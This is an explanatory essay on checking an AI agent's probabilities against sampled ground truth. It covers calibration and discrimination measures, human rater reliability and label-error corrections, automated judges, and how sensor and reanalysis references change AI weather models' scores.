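# Checking an AI model's probabilities against samples of ground truth

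## What it means for a probability to agree with reality

A sampled check of an AI model compares some of the probabilities it states with answers from a source outside the model. For example, an internet provider might have an AI agent that reads 10,000 complaints about slow connections a month and estimates the probability that each customer's line is faulty. Testing a line takes a technician's time, so the provider tests only 200 lines and compares the results with the agent's probabilities. It has to use those 200 comparisons to judge the other 9,800 probabilities and to decide whether to keep acting on the agent's estimates next month.

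### What kind of number the agent gives

The same agent could return several kinds of number, and each needs its own sort of reference answer.

| Output | Example | What to set beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | 0.3 that the line is faulty | A line test: faulty or not |
| Confidence in an answer | "Billing should handle this", 0.7 | An experienced clerk's choice: the answer is right or wrong |
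| Distribution over answers | Billing 0.7, repairs 0.1, sales 0.1, cancellations 0.1 | The same clerk's choice, set against all four numbers |
| Score | Irritation of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Ratings by people who read the message |
| Predicted share of a population | 35% of customers would recommend the company | A survey of customers |

A number labelled "confidence" is not always the chance of being right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits typed decision models, which return a probability for every option the caller supplies and write no text. In these systems, three different formulas are called "confidence". The first takes the largest probability in the distribution, the second rescales that probability so that an even spread over the options gives zero, and the third measures how concentrated the whole distribution is. For the department example in the table, they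 give 0.70, 0.60 and 0.32. Only the 0.70 is meant as a chance of being right, so checking either of the others as if it were one will show an error that isn't there. Scores can also mislead because they are averages over the levels. An even split between "calm" (0) and "furious" (4) gives a score of 2, a level with no probability.

The probability a model gives also depends on the form of the question. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, wrote 92 problems whose true probability follows from the wording, produced 365 versions of them, and put them to a commercial decision model called Jev in three forms. The average distance from the true probability was 0.08 when the question was yes/no, 0.11 when Jev answered on a ten-level score, and 0.24 when it had to choose between "True" and "False". A provider that has checked only the yes/no probabilities therefore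 knows rather little about how accurate the "True"/"False" probabilities are.

One can ask a chatbot to state a probability, or read off the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before the answers. The average word-level confidence rose from 0.15 to 0.73.

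Predicted shares are a different sort of claim because they describe a population without specifying any individual member. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave fourteen decision models the profiles of 100 real employees and asked for each person's answers to a 68-item survey. Averaged over people, the models' probabilities came much closer to the real spread of answers than single rounded answers did. But all fourteen models did worse at forecasting each person's answers than a baseline of how often other respondents gave each answer. A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct spread either. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles and found that models that matched the human mean well could still get the distribution of quantities badly wrong.

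### Why one outcome cannot test one probability

A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or exactly 1. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, that does not make the forecast wrong, since a 30% chance means rain is expected three times in ten. A dry day would not have shown that the forecast was right either, because it would also have been consistent with a forecast of 10% or 40%.

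A long record of outcomes doesn't fully remove the difficulty. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) describe one world where every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another where God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is either 100% or zero. Nobody could tell these worlds apart from a record of the weather. Porcedda could measure the distance to the true probability only because he had built that probability into the problems. The internet provider can see whether a line is faulty, but not whether its true probability of being faulty was 0.3.

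We can measure the average outcome over a group of cases and compare it with the average of a model's probabilities. If the agent gave a 0.3 probability of a faulty line for each of 100 complaints and 55 of the lines were faulty, its probabilities were too low on average, whatever the truth about any one line. Roth and colleagues also show that when two models disagree about many cases, we can use the disagreement to find a large group for which their average predictions clearly differ. Measuring the average outcome in that group refutes at least one of the models.

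But every case belongs to many groups. Suppose 40% of complaints from houses with old copper lines turn out to be real faults, compared with 10% of complaints from customers with new routers, and a complaint comes from a customer with both. A model that sorts complaints by the age of the line gives 0.4, while a model that sorts them by router gives 0.1. Both can be right on average over the groups they use. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two good forecasters give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises it as an objection to the idea that a well-tested risk score has a fixed meaning for the person who receives it, because one would first have to know which group is the right one for that person.

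Errors in different groups can also cancel out. If an agent's probabilities are 0.1 too high in towns and 0.1 too low in villages, and half the complaints come from each, the agent will look perfect unless someone checks the two groups separately. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, found the same model overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, and recommends correcting each question separately. Brom tuned Jev on English messages so that at least 95% of the cases Jev decided alone would be right. With the same tuning, Jev met that target in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

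*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses the decision at hand to choose which groups to check. If getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, you should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. You then only need the forecasts for days above 25% to add up to the number of rainy days among them, and likewise for the days below. Someone who weighs the two outcomes differently will have a different threshold, so a public forecast has to match the frequency of rain at every value it uses. A provider that sends a technician whenever the agent's probability passes 0.25 should at least check the cases above and below 0.25 separately. If faults in business lines cost it more, it should check those separately as well.

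### Calibration, discrimination, agreement and correlation

People use all four words for "the model matches reality", and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

An agent is **calibrated** if, for every probability $v$ it uses, the event happens in a share $v$ of the cases given that probability. Suppose it gives 50 complaints a 0.2 probability of a faulty line and another 50 a probability of 0.8. Calibration requires 10 faulty lines in the first batch and 40 in the second. If there were 25 in each, the total would still equal the sum of the probabilities, which is 50, but neither batch's share of faulty lines would match the probability the agent gave.

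**Discrimination** is how well the probabilities separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. A common measure is the chance that a randomly picked case with the event has a higher probability than a randomly picked case without it. Suppose three faulty lines got 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound lines got 0.5 and 0.1. The faulty line has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the measure is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing every probability by ten leaves the measure at 0.83, although the agent now gives no line more than a 0.09 probability of being faulty. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a model ranks patients correctly by risk but overestimates the risk for all of them. The paper cites a review in which 63% of models had a reported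 figure for discrimination and only 36% had one for calibration.

**Agreement** is how close two sets of values on the same scale are to each other. Suppose the agent scores the irritation in four messages as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and human readers score the same messages as 0, 2, 1 and 3. The scores differ by 1, 0, 2 and 1, which averages to one level.

**Correlation** is how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. Pearson's coefficient, for pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, is

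$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1. For the four messages, the agent's scores differ from their mean by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the readers' scores differ from theirs by −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is $\sqrt{5 \times 5} = 5$, so $r$ is 0.8. Lowering each of the agent's scores by one level halves the average gap to the readers' scores, to 0.5, but $r$ stays at 0.8 because the formula subtracts each side's mean.

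An agent can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing faulty lines from sound ones. Suppose 20% of all complaints come from faulty lines, and the agent answers 0.2 every time. Its answers form a single group, and 20% of that group is faulty, so calibration is perfect, but the answers don't help the provider decide where to send its technicians. If ties count as half, a faulty line outranks a sound one with probability 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Correlation is undefined because the agent's answers never vary, which makes the formula divide by zero. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) accordingly define discrimination by how far a predictor lies from a constant one.

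A forecaster who always gives the overall rate can have a lower calibration error than one who knows the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event, where the probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no two forecasts are the same, each group contains only one event, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1 and differs from the forecast by at least 1/3. Always forecasting the overall rate gives a far lower calibration error. Raw agreement can be inflated in a similar way. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of two automated graders that pass everything and therefore agree 100% of the time. A check therefore needs a measure of discrimination as well as calibration, or a single measure that reflects both, such as the Brier score,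 which is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome.

### The steps of a sampled check

The provider has five things to do, and the order matters because each step limits the ones after it.

1. *Choose the reference source.* It could ask technicians for a verdict, read a test device on the line, or wait and see which lines show up in the repair records. It should also fix what counts as "faulty" before anyone has seen the agent's numbers.
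2. *Draw the cases.* Two hundred complaints from customers who rang twice tell the provider about customers who ring twice. To say anything about all 10,000 it needs to know what chance each complaint had of entering the sample.
3. *Schedule the draws.* It can test 200 lines on the first of the month or 50 a week. A weekly draw notices a change sooner and leaves fewer cases to judge it by. If the reference source is the repair record, the answers arrive weeks late in any case.
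4. *Compare.* The measure has to suit the output and the decision. Narrow groups run out of cases quickly: 200 lines spread evenly over ten probability groups leave 20 in each, and if the true rate in one of them is 30%, finding 4 faulty lines or 8 would be nothing unusual.
5. *Decide.* The provider keeps the agent, corrects its numbers or stops using them, preferably by a rule it wrote down beforehand. The rule has to allow for luck in the sample. When Brom picked cut-offs by the best estimate from a sample, the accuracy they were supposed to secure failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that demands a statistical safety margin failed in none.

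Höltgen bounds the risk that a sample of 200 cases hides a large average error. Suppose the agent's probabilities are 0.2 too high on average over the whole month. If the draw is random, the share of possible samples of size $d$ in which the average error looks smaller than 0.05 is below $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, d \times 0.15^2)$. For 200 cases that is about 10.5% (Höltgen's text has "less than 10%", slightly lower than his formula gives), and for 500 cases 0.4%. These are upper limits, so the real risk is lower. They cover only the average error over all complaints, so an agent whose errors in towns and villages cancel out would pass with a sample of any size.

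### "Ground truth" is a measurement too

Validity is whether a measurement supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, so the same numbers can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė take the term from the standards for psychological testing. They consider synthetic survey answers valid for a use if those answers support the same interpretations as human answers would.

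The reference source has to meet that demand too. The provider's "ground truth" is a technician's verdict, and the technician may have tested the line in dry weather when it fails only in rain. An engineer also chose the test device's cut-off for noise. Höltgen points out that even for rain, somebody must decide how much water counts and over what area, and that the choice depends partly on what people care about. In Kim and Kang's experiments, an answer counted as correct if it contained the accepted answer or the accepted answer contained it. Requiring an exact match changed the measured quality of the models' confidence, even though the answers were the same.

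Errors in the reference answers also count against the agent. If technicians misjudge one line in twenty, an agent that assigned probability 1 to the true state of every line would still disagree with them on about ten of the 200.

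## Human raters as the source of truth

For outputs such as how irritated a message sounds or whether a reply was helpful, the provider has to ask people, because no instrument can measure these the way a technician can test a line. People make mistakes and often disagree with one another.

### How raters produce labels

Suppose the provider wants to check the agent's irritation scores, which run from 0 to 4. It writes instructions that define each level with an example message and explain how to score awkward cases such as sarcasm. Several raters then score each message separately, without seeing the agent's score. The provider combines their ratings by taking the average or the majority, or by adjudication, in which a more experienced person decides the cases where the raters disagreed.

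Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, give detailed advice on using human raters in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide to searching the logs of AI systems. They consider one careful rater enough for an objective feature, such as whether a software tool ran successfully, though a second can catch lapses of attention. For subjective features, such as tone, they recommend several raters. Raters should not know the automated output or the result the researcher hopes for, and anyone checking their own system should shuffle the cases. They suggest combining ratings by majority vote or the Delphi method, in which raters answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and then revise their own. They also recommend studying the disagreements, which may come from an ambiguous category or a missing level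 on the scale.

Adjudication can favour the agent if the provider asks for a second opinion only when the rater and the agent disagree. On a yes/no question, every label that changes then moves towards the agent's answer, and cases where both made the same mistake are never reviewed. The provider should choose cases for adjudication without looking at the agent's output.

Some evidence suggests that blinding matters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people a web page that described a chatbot model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. Each person then worked on three tasks with that model, which was one of six. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after people used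 the model but did not close, although the description did not affect the quality of their work. These participants rated a whole model after using it, so the effect on ratings of single messages could be smaller. The provider also worries that a rater who sees that the agent gave a message a 3 may settle on 3 as well, and the check would then count the agent's mistake as agreement.

### One right answer, or a spread of opinions

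If ten technicians split evenly over whether a line is faulty, five of them are wrong. But if ten readers split evenly over whether a message is a calm joke or a furious complaint, perhaps nobody is wrong, and the agent should have predicted an even split. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction between tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another and matters of perception such as how readable a text is. A majority vote suits the first kind of task, but for matters of perception it discards the disagreement between raters, which is part of the answer.

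For perception, we can compare the agent's distribution over the possible answers with the distribution of the raters' answers. Call the raters' distribution $P$ and the agent's $Q$, and let $M$ be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

where the sums run over the possible answers $c$. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

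If half the readers rate a message 0 and half rate it 4, an agent that puts all its probability on 2 matches the readers' average exactly, but its divergence is 1 because no reader chose 2. An agent that puts 0.8 on 0 and 0.2 on 4 misses the average by 1.2 levels, but its divergence is only 0.07. However, the divergence ignores the order of the levels. If every reader says 4, an agent certain of 3 and an agent certain of 0 both get a divergence of 1, so it helps to also report the gap between the agent's average and the readers' average.

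A few ratings don't show a distribution very well. If readers in general are split evenly between two answers, three raters will still all agree a quarter of the time. Elangovan and colleagues therefore pool cases. They put all cases with the same median human rating $r$ into a group $B_r$, compare all the human ratings in the group with all the machine ratings, and average over the groups:

$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{|B_r|}{n}\, JS(P_r, Q_r)$$

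Here $n$ is the number of cases. If seven of ten messages have a median rating of 3 and each has three raters, that group has 21 human ratings and a weight of 0.7. Pooling can hide errors on individual messages. If all the raters give a message 1 and the agent gives it 4, the mismatch may be barely noticeable among the other messages in its group. The paper recommends also reporting results separately for the cases where people agree.

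### The highest correlation a flawless agent can expect

Write a rating as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the true score of the case and $E$ is the rater's error. For a matter of perception, $T$ can be the average that a very large group of suitable raters would give. Assume that the errors average zero and are unrelated both to the true scores and to the agent's outputs $A$. Rater reliability, the share of variance in ratings that comes from the cases, is

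$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Since the errors are unrelated to the agent's outputs, the covariance of $A$ with the ratings equals its covariance with the true scores. The ratings vary more than the true scores do, however, and correlation divides by that variation:

$$r(A,X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,T)}{\mathrm{sd}(A)\,\mathrm{sd}(X)} = r(A,T)\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(T)}{\mathrm{sd}(X)} = r(A,T)\,\sqrt{\rho}$$

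A flawless agent has $r(A,T) = 1$, so the highest expected correlation is $\sqrt{\rho}$. The correlation in a particular sample can be slightly higher or lower by chance.

To estimate $\rho$, the provider can have two people rate the same messages separately. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their ratings equals $\rho$. When that correlation is 0.5, a perfect agent's ratings correlate at 0.71 with either person's. An agent can therefore agree with one person better than a second person does and still be far from perfect.

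Averaging $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, three raters together have a reliability of $3 \times 0.5 / (1 + 2 \times 0.5) = 0.75$. The last column of the table shows how closely the agent would have to follow the true scores to reach an expected $r$ of 0.8.

| Raters per case | Reliability of their average | Highest expected r | Correlation with true scores needed for r = 0.8 |
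|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

A provider that uses one such rater and requires an $r$ of at least 0.8 should expect to reject a flawless agent. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a flawless agent would pass in about one in a thousand samples of 200 cases. Larger samples would make a pass even rarer, because the measured $r$ would tend to be closer to 0.71. The provider needs more raters per case, better instructions or a lower threshold.

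Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of the rater's scores, gives an estimate of the correlation with the true scores. If $\rho$ is 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.60 with a single rater becomes 0.85. If the reliability estimate is too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1.

Reliability depends on the cases as well as the raters. Suppose the true scores and the errors both have a variance of 1, so that $\rho$ is 0.5. If the provider checks only messages that are about equally angry, the variance of the true scores might drop to 0.1. The same raters still make errors of the same size, but their reliability falls to 0.09 and the highest expected $r$ falls to 0.30.

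### Correcting imperfect yes/no labels

Rater errors also distort simple counts. Suppose clerks check whether the agent sent each complaint to the right department. They catch 80% of its wrong choices, but they also flag 5% of its right ones. If the agent sent 80 of 1,000 complaints to the wrong department, the clerks would flag 64 of those and 46 of the other 920, for a total of 110. The provider would then measure an error rate of 11% when the true rate is 8%.

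Medical statisticians have long used a correction for this problem, because a screening test also misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones. Let $\theta$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of errors the raters catch, $f$ the share of good outputs they wrongly flag, and $q$ the share they flag overall. Then

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.11-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.08$$

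*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to human checks of language models and calculates how much it reduces precision. When $s$ and $f$ are known, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1/(s-f)^2$, here 1.78. With 200 checked complaints, the standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for perfect labels.

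In practice the provider also has to estimate $s$ and $f$, using complaints whose right department it has established more carefully. If it estimates them from 50 wrong choices and 50 right ones, the formula in Choi and colleagues gives a standard error of about 4.8 points for the corrected rate. Even if clerks checked every complaint the company ever received, about 3.8 points of uncertainty would remain. Nearly all of that comes from $f$, because most of the agent's choices are right and a small error in $f$ affects all the right ones. The provider would do better to do most of its careful checking on right choices.

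Label errors also make a calibrated agent look miscalibrated. Suppose the agent states a perfectly calibrated probability that each of its choices is wrong. The clerks would flag 12.5% of the cases where it stated 0.1 and 72.5% of the cases where it stated 0.9, so the agent would look far too confident. The provider can correct the flag rate for each group separately if the clerks have the same error rates in every group. That assumption may fail if the agent is unsure about the same complaints that confuse the clerks.

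When nobody knows $s$ and $f$, an observed 11% is compatible with very different true rates. The true rate could be zero if the clerks wrongly flag 11% of right choices, or 22% if they never flag a right choice and catch only half of the wrong ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that one noisy label per output generally can't determine the true rate without further assumptions, repeated ratings or adjudication. If all the clerks misread an instruction in the same way, even repeated ratings won't reveal the mistake, because the clerks will agree with each other.

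### What happens when models and raters disagree

Much of the evidence on agreement between models and raters comes from automated judges, models that score another model's outputs in place of a human rater. Researchers often accept such a judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues tested this comparison on several datasets with multiple human labels per item. One dataset, MNLI, has about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people labeled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers drew 20 answers per pair from Claude 3 Sonnet and compared the most common answer with the majority human label. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

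| MNLI pairs | Share of pairs | Human-human alpha | Machine-human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model does worse than people on the pairs where they were unanimous, and it seems to match them overall only because of its apparent advantage on the pairs where they disagreed. When the researchers simulated a labeller that answers at random, it also appeared to agree with people better than they agreed with each other, provided enough of the items were uncertain. This happens because two people who give different answers don't agree at all, so a third answer can't agree with them any less.

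Choosing only the unanimous pairs guarantees the 1.00, and a sixth person would surely have disagreed on some of them. It is more informative that the model's answer differed from the unanimous human answer on 11% of those pairs, and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset, even though most of these questions have one right answer and five people had agreed on it.

The overall comparison is also uneven, because the 0.70 measures agreement between individuals, while the 0.72 measures the model's agreement with a majority of five, which is a much less noisy target. If we treat alpha as a reliability, which is only a rough approximation for answers without a numerical scale, the Spearman-Brown formula gives five people a reliability of 0.92. A flawless model would then have an expected agreement of about 0.96, well above this model's 0.72.

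A model can also use the rating scale oddly even when its overall agreement with experts is reasonable. Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 and reached an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median, not far below the 0.55 among the experts. But it gave no summary a 1 and hardly any a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on such tasks. Pooling clear and unclear items would still be a problem, since it also affects a random labeller. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger models. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three automated judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated the assessments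 of 22 cases, scoring how comprehensive each of four steps in the argument was compared with the court's own reasoning.

The judges agreed with each other far more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But each judge's rank correlation with the students' average was weak, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern shared among models and can't replace human raters.

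The weak correlations are a reason not to replace the students with a model, but they are poor evidence that the models were wrong. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their alpha was low largely because almost all ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little variation between cases. If we again treat alpha as a reliability, the average of three raters at 0.09 has a reliability of 0.23, so a flawless judge could expect a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. GPT-5.5's correlation was roughly two-thirds of that.

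We also can't determine from the ratings alone whether the judges agreed with each other because they shared a mistake or because they applied the instructions more consistently than the students did. The pattern disappeared for conciseness, where the judges' alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. However, both groups ranked the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. I would conclude from the study only that agreement among several models doesn't amount to several independent confirmations.

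### When the agent and the raters share a bias

The limit of $\sqrt{\rho}$ depends on the assumption that the raters' errors are unrelated to the agent's outputs. If the agent makes the same mistakes as the raters, it can exceed the limit and score higher for being wrong.

Suppose half the variance in irritation ratings comes from true irritation, 30% from message length, which raters mistake for irritation, and 20% from random slips, and that the three are uncorrelated. An agent that gives the true irritation every time has an expected $r$ of 0.71 with the ratings. An agent that also reproduces the raters' mistake about length has an expected $r$ of 0.89 with the ratings, although its correlation with true irritation is only 0.79. With a threshold of 0.8, the provider would keep the worse agent and reject the perfect one.

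Hiring more raters would average out the random slips but not the mistake about length, so the truthful agent could never get beyond 0.79, while the biased one would approach 1. The provider wouldn't notice the problem by comparing two raters either. Their ratings would correlate at 0.8 because they share the mistake, and the provider would take that for high reliability.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found something like this in datasets used to test fact-checking models. A summary should count as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. The researchers suspected that people also accept summaries in which most sentences are right. They had five open models judge each sentence, then combined the judgments in two ways, by the strict rule and by a plain average. The average correlated better with the human labels for all five models on two of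 the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. In the largest dataset, the strongest model's correlation was 0.47 with averaging and 0.39 with the strict rule.

A more innocent explanation is that a single false alarm by the model makes a summary fail the strict rule but barely changes the average. The researchers checked the models on 492 sentences that a person had labelled, and found error rates too low to explain the result. They also looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models flagged the same sentence. A person checked 78 of those sentences against the source and confirmed the error in 61. So a checker that passes summaries with an occasional false sentence can match the human labels better than one that applies the written definition. Asking raters to mark every sentence, and then applying the strict rule to their marks, should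 help more than asking more people for an overall verdict.

### Do ratings measure the intended quality?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this worry further. Researchers usually justify an automated judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Social scientists call this convergent validity, meaning that a new measure gains credibility by agreeing with an established one. The argument works only if the established measure is valid, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that human ratings of generated text are. It cites a review of twenty years of such ratings, which found that researchers often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all, and gave raters vague instructions. Raters may therefore have judged something other than what the researchers intended, in which case a high correlation shows only that the automated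 judge measures the same unintended thing.

Their example is SummEval, the collection of rated summaries that Elangovan and colleagues also used. Its raters compared five summaries side by side and scored the fluency of each from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Later researchers tested automated judges against these ratings but gave the judges different tasks. One study used a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency. A second kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third had the judge choose the more fluent of two summaries, without defining fluency. We can't tell from a judge's correlation with the original ratings which idea of fluency it has captured.

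For some questions, human perception is the thing we want to measure. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about research on words. If you want to know how familiar people find a word, their ratings are at least a plausible measure by definition, while a model's estimates have to be validated. In the paper's test on English words, a model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, or 0.9 after extra training on such ratings. Because there is no deeper familiarity behind what people report, high agreement with their ratings is good evidence that the model's estimates are valid.

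I think this reply works for judging how irritated a message sounds to readers, as long as the raters resemble the readers the provider cares about. It doesn't work for judging whether a summary is faithful or a legal argument is sound, because all the raters can be wrong about those. Chehbouni and colleagues still think automated judges can be valuable when researchers implement them properly, and clearer definitions and better instructions could reduce most of the faults they describe.

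Whether raters can supply the ground truth also depends on how the provider uses the irritation scores. If it uses them to decide which customers to call before they cancel, it needs to know who is likely to leave. A customer who has already chosen another company may still write politely, so the raters could agree perfectly about the tone of the message without helping the provider identify who will leave. The provider would have to compare their ratings with its records of who cancelled.

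## Sensors and historical records as the source of truth

The provider can avoid relying on people's judgement by putting a test device on each line, or by looking up later which lines needed repair and which customers left. But devices and records have errors too, and taking more readings often doesn't remove those errors.

### Noise, drift and mismatch

Suppose the test device measures how much of the signal a line loses, in decibels, and the provider calls a line faulty if the loss is above 40. A technician who tests one line five times in a row might read 38, 41, 39, 40 and 42. This random variation is **noise**, and averaging several readings reduces it. Like the random errors of raters, noise lowers the correlation we can expect from even a perfect agent.

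**Drift** is a gradual change in the device. If its readings rise by half a decibel a month, after a year they are 6 decibels too high, and a good line with a loss of 35 decibels counts as faulty. Averaging doesn't help, because every reading is off by the same amount. For the same reason, the correlation between the agent's outputs and the readings in any one month hardly changes, while the agent's probabilities gradually come to look too low. The provider can detect drift by regularly testing the device on a line whose loss it knows. US emissions rules, which a later section covers, require plants to compare their chimney monitors with samples taken by hand.

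Some sensors work well only in certain conditions. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026), which reconstructs the atmosphere from scattered observations, leaves out weather-balloon humidity readings from above the 300 hPa pressure level (roughly 9 km up) because the sensors are unreliable there.

A reading can also be accurate but describe the wrong place or time. If a line slows down only in the evening, a test at noon will miss the problem. Similarly, a weather station measures one point, while a model typically predicts an average over a grid square, often about 28 km from north to south. *Simulation and evaluation of local daily temperature and precipitation series* (2025) warns that gridded weather data will predict a station's readings poorly if the station is much higher or lower than the average ground in its square. Air usually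 cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so a station 500 metres above that average could be 3°C colder than a correct prediction for the square.

### How the reference changes an AI weather model's score

Researchers have checked the same AI weather models against several references, so it is possible to see how much the choice of reference matters. The usual one is ERA5, a **reanalysis**, or model-based reconstruction of past weather, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF runs a weather model over past decades and repeatedly corrects it towards the observations of the time. This gives a value for every square of a global grid, including squares without a weather station. Most AI weather models were also trained on ERA5, so checking against it can give a model a better score for reproducing ERA5's errors.

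Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared seven AI models' forecasts for India with ERA5 and with readings from 458 weather stations. The models' average errors were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Six of the seven came closest to ERA5. The exception, Aurora, was trained on sixteen sources of model output and came closest to ECMWF's high-resolution forecast.

The researchers conclude that checks against a reanalysis can overstate a model's skill. But part of the gap probably comes from the stations. Suppose a forecast typically misses the true average temperature of a grid square by 2°C, and the station typically differs from that average by 1.5°C. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares add, so the forecast typically misses the station by $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$°C, which is 25% more than it misses the true average. The instruments can also be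 wrong. When the models seemed to predict slightly too much monsoon rain, Gupta and colleagues suspected the rain gauges, which can under-read because of splashing and strong wind.

A different reference can make every model look worse, but it can also change their order, which matters more to someone choosing between them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI models with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of record heat in 2022. Each system produces an ensemble, a set of at least 50 forecasts for the same moment, and its probability of a new record is the share of those forecasts that exceed the old one. The table compares the AI models' Brier scores with those of the physics-based ensemble for forecasts made three days ahead.

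| Reference | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's operational analysis | 24% better | 21% better |
| ERA5 | Worse | Worse |
| 5,778 weather stations | 10% better | 7% better |

ECMWF's forecasts start from its operational analysis, an estimate of the current weather, and both AI models had trained on that analysis. It often differs from ERA5 on where and when records fell. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. A high probability for a record that appears only in the analysis counted as a hit when scored against the analysis and as a false alarm when scored against ERA5. A version of WeatherGen trained on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern for 2020, doing worst of all the models against the operational analysis but beating the physics-based ensemble against ERA5.

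The station results are the best evidence that the two AI models were better, since neither model learned directly from the stations. The stations are not fully independent, though, because both ERA5 and the operational analysis use their readings. Every system also looked much worse at anticipating records when checked against the stations instead of the operational analysis. The share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble rose from 9–21% to 50–52% for the AI models and from 39–45% to 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

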